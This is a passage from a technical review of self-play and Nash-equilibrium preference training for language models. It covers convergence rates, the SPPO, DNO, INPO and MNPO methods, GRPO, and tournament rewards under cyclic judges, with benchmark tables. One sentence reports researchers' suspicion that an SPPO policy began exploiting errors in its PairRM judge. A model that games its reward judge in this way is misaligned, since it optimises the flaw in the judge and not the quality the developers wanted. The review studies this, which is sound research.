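Convergence is harder to guarantee for the final policy than for the average policy. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), if each player sees only its own action and the payoff, the best possible rate for the final policy is $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10,000 comparisons for the average policy, but a million for the final policy in expectation and 100 million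 with high probability.

Preference training avoids this penalty because the developer sees both responses in each comparison. The same paper gives an algorithm that uses this information to bring the final policy's rate back to $t^{-1/2}$. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) achieves this rate with the best possible dependence on the number of responses, up to logarithmic factors. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a more general reduction that converts guarantees for the average into guarantees for the final policy.

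Sampling also causes problems when the policy rarely produces the responses that matter. If the reference policy almost never writes C, a run may include thousands of comparisons in which A beats B and none that show C beats A. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can keep INPO, a self-play method that approximates the exponential update on the penalized game, far from equilibrium for a long time. In the game they construct, with probability at least $1-\delta$, INPO's duality gap stays above a constant until the number of samples exceeds $\tfrac{\delta}{4} e^{1/(4\beta)}$. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 6,700 samples with $\beta = 0.02$ and 1.8 billion with $\beta = 0.01$.

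Weakening the penalty brings the target closer to the original equilibrium, but in such a game it also makes the target exponentially harder to find. To avoid this, Nan and colleagues train an additional policy to look for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game, then compare its responses with those of earlier policies. The judge then evaluates rare responses such as C long before the main policy would produce them.

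## What Nash-style training of language models does in practice

Self-play training of language models rarely meets the conditions of the convergence theorems. Developers often run only three rounds, estimate preferences from a few samples and keep a single checkpoint. The self-play methods Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), SPPO and INPO all approximate the exponential update, but in many of the experiments the training signal could not have contained a preference cycle.

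### The update as a regression

Taking logarithms of the exponential update, with $Z_t$ as its normalizing constant, gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

A language model can compute the left side for any response it has sampled. A developer can therefore estimate the win rates of some samples and fit the log-ratios to those estimates. The obstacle is $Z_t$, a sum over every possible response.

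SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$ and minimizes the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]^2.$$

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, the constant is very accurate at the start. With a uniform policy and $\eta = 10$, it is 5, while $\log Z_t$ is 5.03. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced SPPO, acknowledges that the method also needs samples that cover the possible responses well.

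Sampling error is a bigger problem here. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), SPPO generates several responses per prompt and estimates each one's win rate by comparing them with one another. A's true margin against the uniform policy is 0.033, but the standard error would be 0.038 if the judge reported exact probabilities against five random opponents. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes SPPO's margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them by how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

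DNO and INPO avoid $Z_t$ by working with pairs. Let

$$\Delta(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

Under the exact update, $\Delta(y, y')$ equals $\eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$, because $Z_t$ cancels. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), Rosset, Cheng and colleagues fit this relation with a cross-entropy loss, where the prediction is $\sigma(\Delta/\eta)$ and the target is the sigmoid of the difference in win rates.

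INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), adds a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. In $\Delta$, it replaces $\pi_t$ with Nash-MD's geometric mixture of $\pi_t$ and the reference policy. It also removes the need to estimate win rates at all. The judge gives one verdict on each pair, and the policy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(y^+, y^-) - \eta/2)^2\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the loser. This has the same solution as fitting the exact win rates, because a response with a higher win rate turns up as the winner more often.

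The shortcut requires two independent samples from the current policy and a judge that picks each winner with probability $P$. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that most implementations instead always label the higher-scoring response as the winner. Always taking the majority verdict has a similar effect, and in the example it would move the unpenalized equilibrium to a probability of one third for each response.

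*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of pairwise losses. These losses control only the gap between two responses, so training can widen the gap while making both responses less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses that were not sampled. SPPO's loss instead sets a separate target for each response.

### Iterative DPO takes nearly the same step

In each round, iterative DPO samples new pairs from the current policy, which here is also the reference policy, and minimizes $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta(y^+, y^-))$. This amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to the judge's verdicts on these pairs, so the rewards rank responses by their win rate against the current policy.

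The sizes of the rewards also nearly match. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so when win rates are close, reward differences are about four times the differences in win rate. The new policy is then approximately

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{4P(y \succ \pi_t)/\beta},$$

which is the exponential update with $\eta = 4/\beta$. In the example, one round of DPO from a uniform policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives A 79% of the probability, and so does the exponential update with $\eta = 40$.

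Iterative DPO with a pairwise judge is therefore already close to self-play. Rosset and colleagues similarly suggest that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes the practical version of DNO as iterative DPO. Like the exponential update, iterative DPO should also cycle when the judge's preferences are cyclic.

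### Practical DNO, step by step

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran on language models works as follows.

1. The policy generates five responses to each prompt, and a stronger teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, supplies a sixth, called the gold response.
2. GPT-4-Turbo reads all six together and gives each a score out of 6.
3. The developer pairs every response that scored 5 or 6 with each response that scored at least two points less. A one-point gap is enough if the better response came from the policy.
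4. The developer adds pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, 15% of those from the round before, and so on. This is called look-back.
5. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

After training, the developer keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data, although the theorem for DNO concerns the average of all the policies.

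The second step matters most for cycles. The annotator sees the responses side by side but gives each a single number, so the pairs for a prompt are always consistent with a ranking. The exact update also uses one number per response in each round, but that number is a win rate against the current policy. In the example, C's win rate overtakes A's as the policy shifts towards A. A fixed quality score would keep A ranked above C, and training would end at A instead of the equilibrium mixture.

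The scores may not be entirely fixed. The gold responses never changed, yet their average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo may have graded them more harshly as the policy's responses improved, or the later prompts may have been harder. Either way, GPT-4-Turbo rated each prompt's responses in only one round, so the ratings for a prompt contain no cycles.

The DPO loss also exaggerates small preferences. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target in DNO's theoretical loss cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. For A and B against a uniform policy, the target is 0.512, but DPO sets it to 1 for every pair. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large gap, but a two-point gap in a rubric score does not correspond to a known difference in win rate.

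Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 22.6%, compared with 19.5% after four epochs of DPO on a fixed dataset. A DNO run with six rounds and about ten times as many prompts reached 33.1%.

One of their side experiments helps explain the gain. They shuffled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them for one epoch. Its win rate was 18.6%, four points below DNO's, although both used the same pairs. This suggests that it helps to train each policy on its own recent samples and update the reference along with it. However, the shuffled run scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that a judge grades from 1 to 10.

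### An independent re-implementation

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt practical DNO from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024 on two small open-weight models, with GPT-4o as the teacher. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral.

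The method therefore works on more than one base model, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each figure comes from a single training run. GPT-4o also wrote the gold responses, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the final comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the smaller Llama model reached 40.1%, a gain 62% as large as the original, though GPT-4o was still the final judge.

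Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. For the last two rows of the table, they started from a model already fine-tuned on highly rated responses, so those rows should be compared with each other.

| Llama 3.1 8B, third round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full procedure** | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| **No gold responses** | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
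| **Gold response always preferred** | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| **Only pairs in which the gold response wins** | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| **Fine-tuned first, with look-back** | 44.9% | 45.1% | 4,342 |
| **Fine-tuned first, no look-back** | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Gold responses and look-back seem to matter a great deal by the length-controlled measure, but the raw win rates differ much less. The evidence for a large effect therefore depends on a statistical correction for length, which Tsai and colleagues did not validate for responses this long.

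Differences between pipelines could also account for effects of this size. In a separate set of runs, the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% as the minimum score gap varied from one to five points. The run with a two-point gap scored 37.7%, while the full procedure in the table, with the same gap, scored 43.9%. That six-point difference came from different training scripts and a cap on training steps, or from chance, and it is about as large as the effect of removing the gold responses.

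The number of samples per prompt made little difference. The win rate was 44.9% with one sample, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. Self-play compares a policy's responses with one another, but a single sample can only be compared with the gold response. Since the model did about as well with one sample, learning from a teacher can account for the gain in these experiments without self-play.

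### Penalties and extra players

Tang and colleagues tested whether penalizing distance from the reference policy improves SPPO. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO), adds a term $\lambda R(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the SPPO loss, where $R$ can be the usual KL divergence, the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, or another measure of distance. The judge was PairRM, a small model that reads two responses together and can therefore produce cyclic preferences.

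After three rounds on Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.5% for SPPO and 35.4% for RSPO with both KL terms. The best penalties raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The penalty was chosen separately for each model, but SPPO was run with its default settings, so tuning may explain some of the difference.

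Their SPPO run on Mistral peaked in the third of nine rounds, and they suspect that the policy had begun to exploit PairRM's errors. Circling around an equilibrium could also make a benchmark score rise and then fall, and a penalty would help in either case. Comparing the checkpoints using PairRM could help distinguish the two explanations. If the policy was exploiting PairRM's errors, PairRM should still prefer the later checkpoints, but if the policy was circling, PairRM should prefer some earlier checkpoint to a later one.

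The KL penalty also made the answers more varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's samples overlap, fell from 0.758 to 0.691. This could reflect a mixed equilibrium, but any pull towards a varied reference policy would also produce varied answers.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to more than two players. In its theoretical update, a policy starts from the geometric mean of its opponents and gives more probability to responses with a high average win rate against them. If the players share a judge and start from the same model, they remain identical, and the update reduces to the ordinary exponential update.

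In practice, the other players are earlier checkpoints. Both responses in each training pair come from the current policy, so the judge never compares a new response with an old one. The earlier checkpoints affect the update only through the log-ratios, so they act as additional reference policies rather than opponents.

Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge in the final tests.

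| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| **DPO** | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| **SPPO** | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| **INPO** | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| **MNPO** | 57.3% | 52.3% |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is small but seems repeatable. Over three runs it averaged 1.0 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 1.4 with GPT-4.1, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Adding a third player raised the AlpacaEval score by about three points, and adding a fourth raised it by only 0.15.

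None of this shows an advantage on cyclic preferences, because the training labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately. In another version, three policies trained together, each with its own reward model, and scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. The reward models can disagree, but each policy still learns from a single ranking. Wu and colleagues note that this version is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because one policy's gain need not be another's loss.

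Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, the model produced eight images, and five automatic scoring models ranked them. They labeled the image with the best average rank the winner and the one with the worst the loser. Because these labels violate the assumption behind INPO's squared loss, they replaced it with a logistic loss. On the scoring model that measures how well an image matches its prompt, this change raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.8% to 60.3%.

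### Fresh data or the equilibrium objective

An equilibrium objective should make a policy harder to beat, and the duality gap would measure this directly. Wu and colleagues define the gap but report only benchmark scores. The other studies' main results are also mostly win rates against fixed opponents.

| Study | Source of preferences | Could one prompt's labels form a cycle? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
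| Rosset and colleagues | One score per response | No | Benchmark scores |
| Tsai and colleagues | One score per response | No | Win rates against two GPT-4 models |
| Tang and colleagues | PairRM, which compares pairs | Yes, but they report no rate | Benchmark scores and diversity |
| Wu and colleagues | One score per response from each reward model | No | Benchmark scores |
| Hu and colleagues | Average rank across five scoring models | No | Win rates against the starting model |

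Comparing each checkpoint with the one before would not reveal circling, because every exact update beats its predecessor, as Rosset and colleagues prove:

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

Cycles would show up only in comparisons between checkpoints several rounds apart, or against a rival trained specifically to beat the final policy.

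Comparisons with iterative DPO come closer to isolating the effect of the objective, since both methods use fresh samples. Tang and colleagues list two iterative DPO models alongside SPPO, all based on Mistral 7B. After three rounds, the DPO models had length-controlled win rates of 22.3% and 26.4%, and SPPO had 28.5%. The gap between the two DPO models (4.1 points) is larger than the gap between the better one and SPPO (2.1 points), so implementation details may matter as much as the objective. SPPO also uses the size of each win rate and sets a target for each response, either of which could help even if the preferences contain no cycles.

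In the diffusion experiments, Hu and colleagues varied how much the update relied on the original reference policy and how much on the previous policy. Online DPO, which relies only on the reference policy, won 74.8% of comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over the five scoring models. An equal mixture won 78.5%. Pure self-play, which relies only on the previous policy, also did worse than the mixture overall. Both the mixture and online DPO used fresh images, and the labels for each prompt followed a ranking, so they contained no cycles. The mixture's extra 3.7 points therefore came from a better choice of reference rather than from handling cyclic preferences.

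The evidence for fresh data is stronger, though not conclusive. Rosset and colleagues' shuffled run supports it, since the same pairs helped a policy less when it had not produced them. But when Tsai and colleagues removed the gold responses and trained the policy only on its own samples, three rounds gave the same 37.0% as DPO on a fixed dataset. The two runs differed in their data and amount of training, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that new samples help most when the policy also has better responses than its own to learn from.

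## Round-robin and tournament rewards in group-relative training

Many developers train with group-relative reinforcement learning instead of the regression losses of DNO, SPPO and INPO. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training favours those that do better than the rest of the group. A pairwise judge suits this setup because the responses can be compared with one another. If each response's reward is its share of wins, training is a noisy form of self-play because the opponents come from the policy itself, even though the reward resembles a Borda score. Some schemes use a tournament to reduce the number of comparisons, but with a cyclic judge the draw can decide which response wins.

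### The group advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples $G$ responses to a prompt and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The group's mean takes the place of the second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a response's probability, and it usually includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

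Only differences within the group matter. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number.

### What the round-robin reward optimizes

In a round robin, the judge compares all $G(G-1)/2$ pairs and each response earns its share of wins, as in SPO:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge picks $y_i$ over $y_j$, 0 if it picks $y_j$, and one half for a tie. The expected advantage, before division by the standard deviation, follows in three steps.

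1. Every comparison awards one win in total, so the mean reward in a group is always exactly one half.
2. The other $G-1$ responses are independent samples from the policy $\pi$, so the expected reward of a response $y$ is its win rate $P(y \succ \pi)$.
3. The expected advantage of $y$ is therefore its margin over the current policy, $m_\pi(y) = P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12$.

The average update follows the gradient

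$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[m_\pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The rivals are sampled from $\pi$ and change with it. If they were fixed, training would be gradient ascent on the average Borda score. In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, A has the highest expected reward under a uniform policy, 0.533. Once the policy answers A 70% of the time and B and C 15% each, C's expected reward is 0.520 and A's is 0.515, whereas A would still be ahead against a fixed uniform set of rivals.

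The training reward also doesn't measure progress, since its average is one half before and after any improvement. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tournament rewards and uses external benchmarks to track training.

With one verdict per pair, the noise in a response's share of wins has a standard deviation of about 0.19 in a group of 8 and 0.13 in a group of 16. A's expected margin against the uniform policy is only 0.033, so detecting it requires averaging over many groups.

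### Where the update can stop

If each response had its own adjustable logit, the average update would change the logit of $y$ by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,m_\pi(y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The update stops only if this change is zero for every response, which means that every response with positive probability under the policy wins exactly half the time against the policy.

The Nash policy meets this condition, but so does any policy that always gives the same answer. If a policy always answers A, every group consists of copies of A, which win half their comparisons on average. C would beat A 55% of the time, but it never appears in a group.

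Giving C a small probability restores only weak pressure towards it. If the policy answers C 0.1% of the time, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain it. When C appears with 15 copies of A, it wins about 8 of the 15 comparisons on average, but if the verdicts are independent, it wins 7 or fewer about 35% of the time. In those cases, training makes C even rarer, although C is the better reply.

The exponential update studied earlier changes each logit by $\eta\, m_\pi(y)$, without the factor $\pi(y)$ that appears here. The proof that its policy circles outward does not apply directly to this update, but the policy behaves the same way near the Nash policy. The linearized change in the policy is a positive definite matrix times an antisymmetric one. Such a product has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so the update turns the policy around the equilibrium, and each finite step moves it slightly outward.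 In the example, each step turns the policy by about $0.014\eta$ radians, compared with $0.05\eta$ for the exponential update.

Circling can therefore lead to stopping early. As the policy's swings widen, it spends time close to one answer, and a response that is part of the equilibrium may become too rare to sample. The run then settles and appears to have converged to a best response.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

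Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which GRPO would stop. For groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation hardly matters, because the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The expected advantage is $2m_\pi(y)$, and the first part of the objective is the payoff of the Nash game up to constants. Their analysis assumes a separate reward for each response, but only the winner matters in a group of two, so the result also applies to a cyclic judge.

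They also find that GRPO's usual penalty does not act like the KL penalty it was meant to estimate. Its gradient at a stationary policy matches that of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which grows quickly when the policy neglects a response that the reference policy gives. With groups of two and a penalty weight $\beta$, a stationary policy that gives every response some probability satisfies

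$$\pi(y)\left(1 - \frac{2m_\pi(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The bracket must be positive, so no response can have a margin of $\beta/2$ or more over the policy. With $\beta = 0.04$, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a popular training library, every response beats such a policy less than 52% of the time. In the example with a uniform reference, the solution is 41% A, 17% B and 42% C, compared with 33%, 17% and 50% for the Nash policy. The best response against this solution wins 50.4% of the time. GRPO with groups of two thus has a stationary point close to the Nash policy, though the equation does not show that training reaches it.

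The reverse penalty also preserves more variety than an ordinary KL penalty. If A and B are the only responses and the reference produces them equally often, the stationary policy with $\beta = 0.04$ produces A 94% of the time. With an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight, it would produce A over 99.9% of the time.

For large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ is equivalent to replacing the penalty weight $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens.

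With round-robin rewards, dividing by $\sigma$ also keeps the update from shrinking as the policy approaches the equilibrium, where all the margins are zero. In a very large group, each response's share of wins is almost exactly its win rate, so $\sigma$ is almost exactly the standard deviation of the win rates. Against the uniform policy in the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.024, so A's margin of 0.033 becomes an advantage of 1.41. If every margin were ten times smaller, $\sigma$ would be too, and the advantages would be the same.

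Noise partly hides this amplification in smaller groups. With 16 responses and one verdict per pair, random verdicts keep $\sigma$ near 0.13, and A's expected advantage is only about 0.26. A more reliable judge would reduce the noise but also bring back the amplification. Developers can avoid it by subtracting the mean without dividing by $\sigma$. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs on NVIDIA's model that do this, although the rewards there come from task criteria instead of pairwise wins.

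### A cycle inside one group

Suppose a group consists of responses A, B and C, and the judge is certain that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each response wins one of its two comparisons, so all three rewards are one half. The standard deviation is zero, and GRPO sets all the advantages to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the three comparisons.

A fourth response can change this without altering any verdict among the first three. The table gives the advantages in four cases.

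| Fourth response | A | B | C | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loses to all three** | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| **Beats all three** | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| **Beats only B** | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| **Copy of C, ties with C** | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two cases are harmless because training moves away from a bad response or towards a good one and treats the members of the cycle alike. In the third case, B's reward falls because the new response happens to beat it.

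The last case shows self-play within a single group. A second copy of C gives B another win and A another loss, so training shifts the policy towards B. As the policy answers C more often, more groups contain extra copies of C, and B gains more often.

### Elimination brackets

A round robin takes 28 comparisons for 8 responses and 120 for 16, or twice as many if the judge compares each pair in both orders. The responses may also be long. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to plan trips and write research reports, and its judge reads each agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer. The paper replaces the round robin with a seeded knockout tournament.

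1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most likely next token. This response is the anchor.
2. The judge compares the anchor with every other response, in both orders, and the scores determine the seeds.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from the bottom, and so on. Losers drop out.
4. Responses rank by the round they reached, with average scores breaking ties.
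5. The reward is $1 - \mathrm{rank}/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the group size and the winner has rank 0.

The next table compares five schemes on their travel-planning benchmark, using groups of eight. The score is the policy's average win rate against reference plans, and it was 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Scheme | Pairs compared | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor comparisons only** | 7 | 27.8% |
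| **Swiss system, pairing responses with equal records** | 12 | 28.3% |
| **Double elimination, random draw** | 14 | 30.2% |
| **Seeded single elimination** | 14 | 32.5% |
| **Round robin** | 28 | 32.9% |

The knockout did about as well as the round robin while using half the comparisons. With 250 test prompts, though, sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the ranking of the top three schemes is uncertain. Raising the group size from 8 to 16 increased the knockout's score from 32.5% to 41.8%, which was a larger effect than the choice of bracket had.

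With a cyclic judge, the bracket can determine which response wins. If we add to the hard cycle a response D that loses to A, B and C, there are three ways to draw the semifinals.

| Semifinals | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **A–D and B–C** | A–B | A |
| **B–D and A–C** | B–C | B |
| **C–D and A–B** | C–A | C |

The response that plays D first always wins, because the other two play each other and the response that played D beats whichever one advances.

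Seeding does not remove this dependence, because the seeds come from comparisons with the anchor. Suppose the policy mostly answers A, so A is the anchor. C beats A, and B and D lose to it. If the seeds are C, A, B and D, then C meets D, A eliminates B, and C wins the final. Likewise, B wins when C is the anchor, and A wins when B is the anchor. Training would then move the policy toward the answer that beats its most common one, from A to C to B and back to A. But if A's average score across its comparisons makes it the top seed, with C second, then A meets D, B eliminates C, and A wins the final. A small change in the seeding scores can therefore reverse the direction of training.

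Uncertain verdicts weaken the effect but do not remove it. Suppose the judge first compares two of the three responses in the running example, then compares the winner with the third.

| Response | Chance of winning if it waits | Chance if it plays first | Average over a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 57% | 29% | 38.5% |
| **B** | 49% | 21% | 30.3% |
| **C** | 50% | 22% | 31.3% |

Waiting raises each response's chance by about 28 percentage points, much more than the differences between the responses. A random draw gives each response the same chance of waiting, and A comes out ahead, as it does under Borda.

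Economists have studied the same dependence in committees. In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) consider a chair who decides the order of pairwise votes without knowing how members will vote. One good strategy is to start with the chair's two least favourite options, then pit the winner against the next least favourite, and so on. In a cycle of three, the chair's favourite enters last and always wins. The result also applies to an adviser who chooses which questions to ask a single leader with inconsistent preferences. A fixed seeding rule in a tournament bracket can favour some responses just as systematically, even though no one is trying to steer the outcome.

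Converting results to ranks discards the margins of victory. With eight responses and no ties, the best always has an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the judge found a large difference or almost none. In the hard cycle of three, win rates give every response an advantage of zero. A ranking gives +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the policy gets a strong signal about an order that the bracket created.

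### Repeating the tournament

Randomizing the draw and repeating it should average out much of this arbitrariness. Tournament-GRPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, shuffles the responses, splits them into groups of two or four, and has the judge choose the winners of each group from the prompt and a rubric. Each win earns a point. After $M$ repeats, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}},$$

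where $s_i$ is the response's total, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group. If all the totals are equal, every response gets zero. There is also a separate reward for following the required format.

With many repeats, a hard cycle of three should leave the totals nearly equal, but the formula stretches any remaining gap to the full range from 0 to 1. A one-point lead after 100 repeats earns almost the same reward as winning every comparison. Repetition makes the order depend less on any one draw, but the signal falls to zero only when the totals are exactly equal.

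Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer research questions with web search. They used eight responses per prompt and a 72-billion-parameter judge. The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The exhaustive baseline compared all 28 pairs of responses and used each response's share of wins as its reward.

| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch |
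|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| **Groups of two, 1 repeat** | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| **Groups of two, 2 repeats** | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| **Groups of two, 3 repeats** | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| **Groups of two, 4 repeats** | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| **Groups of two, 8 repeats** | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| **Groups of four, 1 repeat** | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **Groups of four, 2 repeats** | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| **Groups of four, 3 repeats** | 42.6 | 46.0 |
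| **Groups of four, 4 repeats** | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| **Groups of four, 8 repeats** | 41.2 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, the best of ten tournament settings scored 55.1, which is 4.5 points above the exhaustive baseline. Each score comes from a single training run. The ten settings average 51.8, only 1.2 points above the baseline, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and four of them fall below the baseline. The best setting is 3.3 points above the average, but if all ten were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would typically be more than 4 points above it.

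The pattern across settings also looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the number of repeats. With groups of two, going from three repeats to four lowered the first-epoch score by 6 points and raised the second-epoch score by 7. Yang and colleagues suggest that sharp two-way contests help early in training and larger groups help later. That is plausible, but showing it would require repeated runs of the same setting.

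The evidence for tournaments is somewhat better with a second judge. When a different Qwen model graded first-epoch checkpoints, the four tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the policy trained on all pairs. On a medical benchmark, however, the tournament policies scored between 51.1 and 52.5, and the all-pairs policy scored 51.7.

Any advantage of tournaments could come from how they distribute rewards rather than from better rankings. In a knockout of eight responses, the winner earns three points, the runner-up two, each losing semifinalist one, and the other four none. This rewards the best responses more heavily than a share of wins does, which could speed up training even with a perfectly consistent judge.

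The saving is also smaller than the number of comparisons suggests. With a group size of two and three repeats, the method makes 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. Scoring each response separately took about 11 hours but led to lower scores in the first epoch.

### Other ways to save comparisons

The scheme that needs the fewest comparisons gives each response one opponent. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the group into random pairs, so 16 responses need 8 comparisons. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the method discards the pair if the verdict changes.

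Dropping those pairs does not bias the average signal. Suppose the judge picks $y$ with probability $a$ when it comes first and $b$ when it comes second, and the two verdicts are independent. The chance of two wins minus the chance of two losses is

$$ab - (1-a)(1-b) = a + b - 1,$$

which is twice the margin of $y$ after averaging over both orders. The basic scheme is therefore self-play with very noisy estimates. No group can reveal a cycle, because each response meets only one rival, but the policy can still cycle over many updates. Cao and colleagues change this basic signal in two ways, by giving longer winners a smaller reward and by adding a bonus for responses that differ in meaning from the others.

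Another option is to compare the whole group with one randomly chosen member. If the reference response is a fresh sample from the policy, the expected reward is again the win rate $P(y \succ \pi)$. But the responses share an opponent, so their errors are correlated. If the judge is cyclic and the reference is A, the update shifts the policy towards C, which beats A. These errors cancel over many prompts only if training takes small steps. ArenaRL's anchor is the most likely response, not a random sample, so rewards measured against it do not match the win rate even on average.

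*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping pairwise judging during training. It reports that judging $n$ responses takes roughly $n^2$ comparisons for all pairs, $n \log n$ for an existing knockout method and $n$ for a random reference, and notes that nobody has measured how much accuracy the random-reference method loses. The paper's judge learns from pairwise preferences but scores each response alone. This takes one call per response and rules out cycles within a group, but it loses any preference information that a scalar reward cannot express.

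Newer methods make the comparisons more detailed but handle cycles the same way. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the seeded knockout and has the judge also identify the steps that decided each win. Those steps receive extra credit, which is larger for wins in later rounds because the opponents should be stronger. In a cycle, a response may reach the later rounds through a favourable draw, and its steps then get the extra credit.

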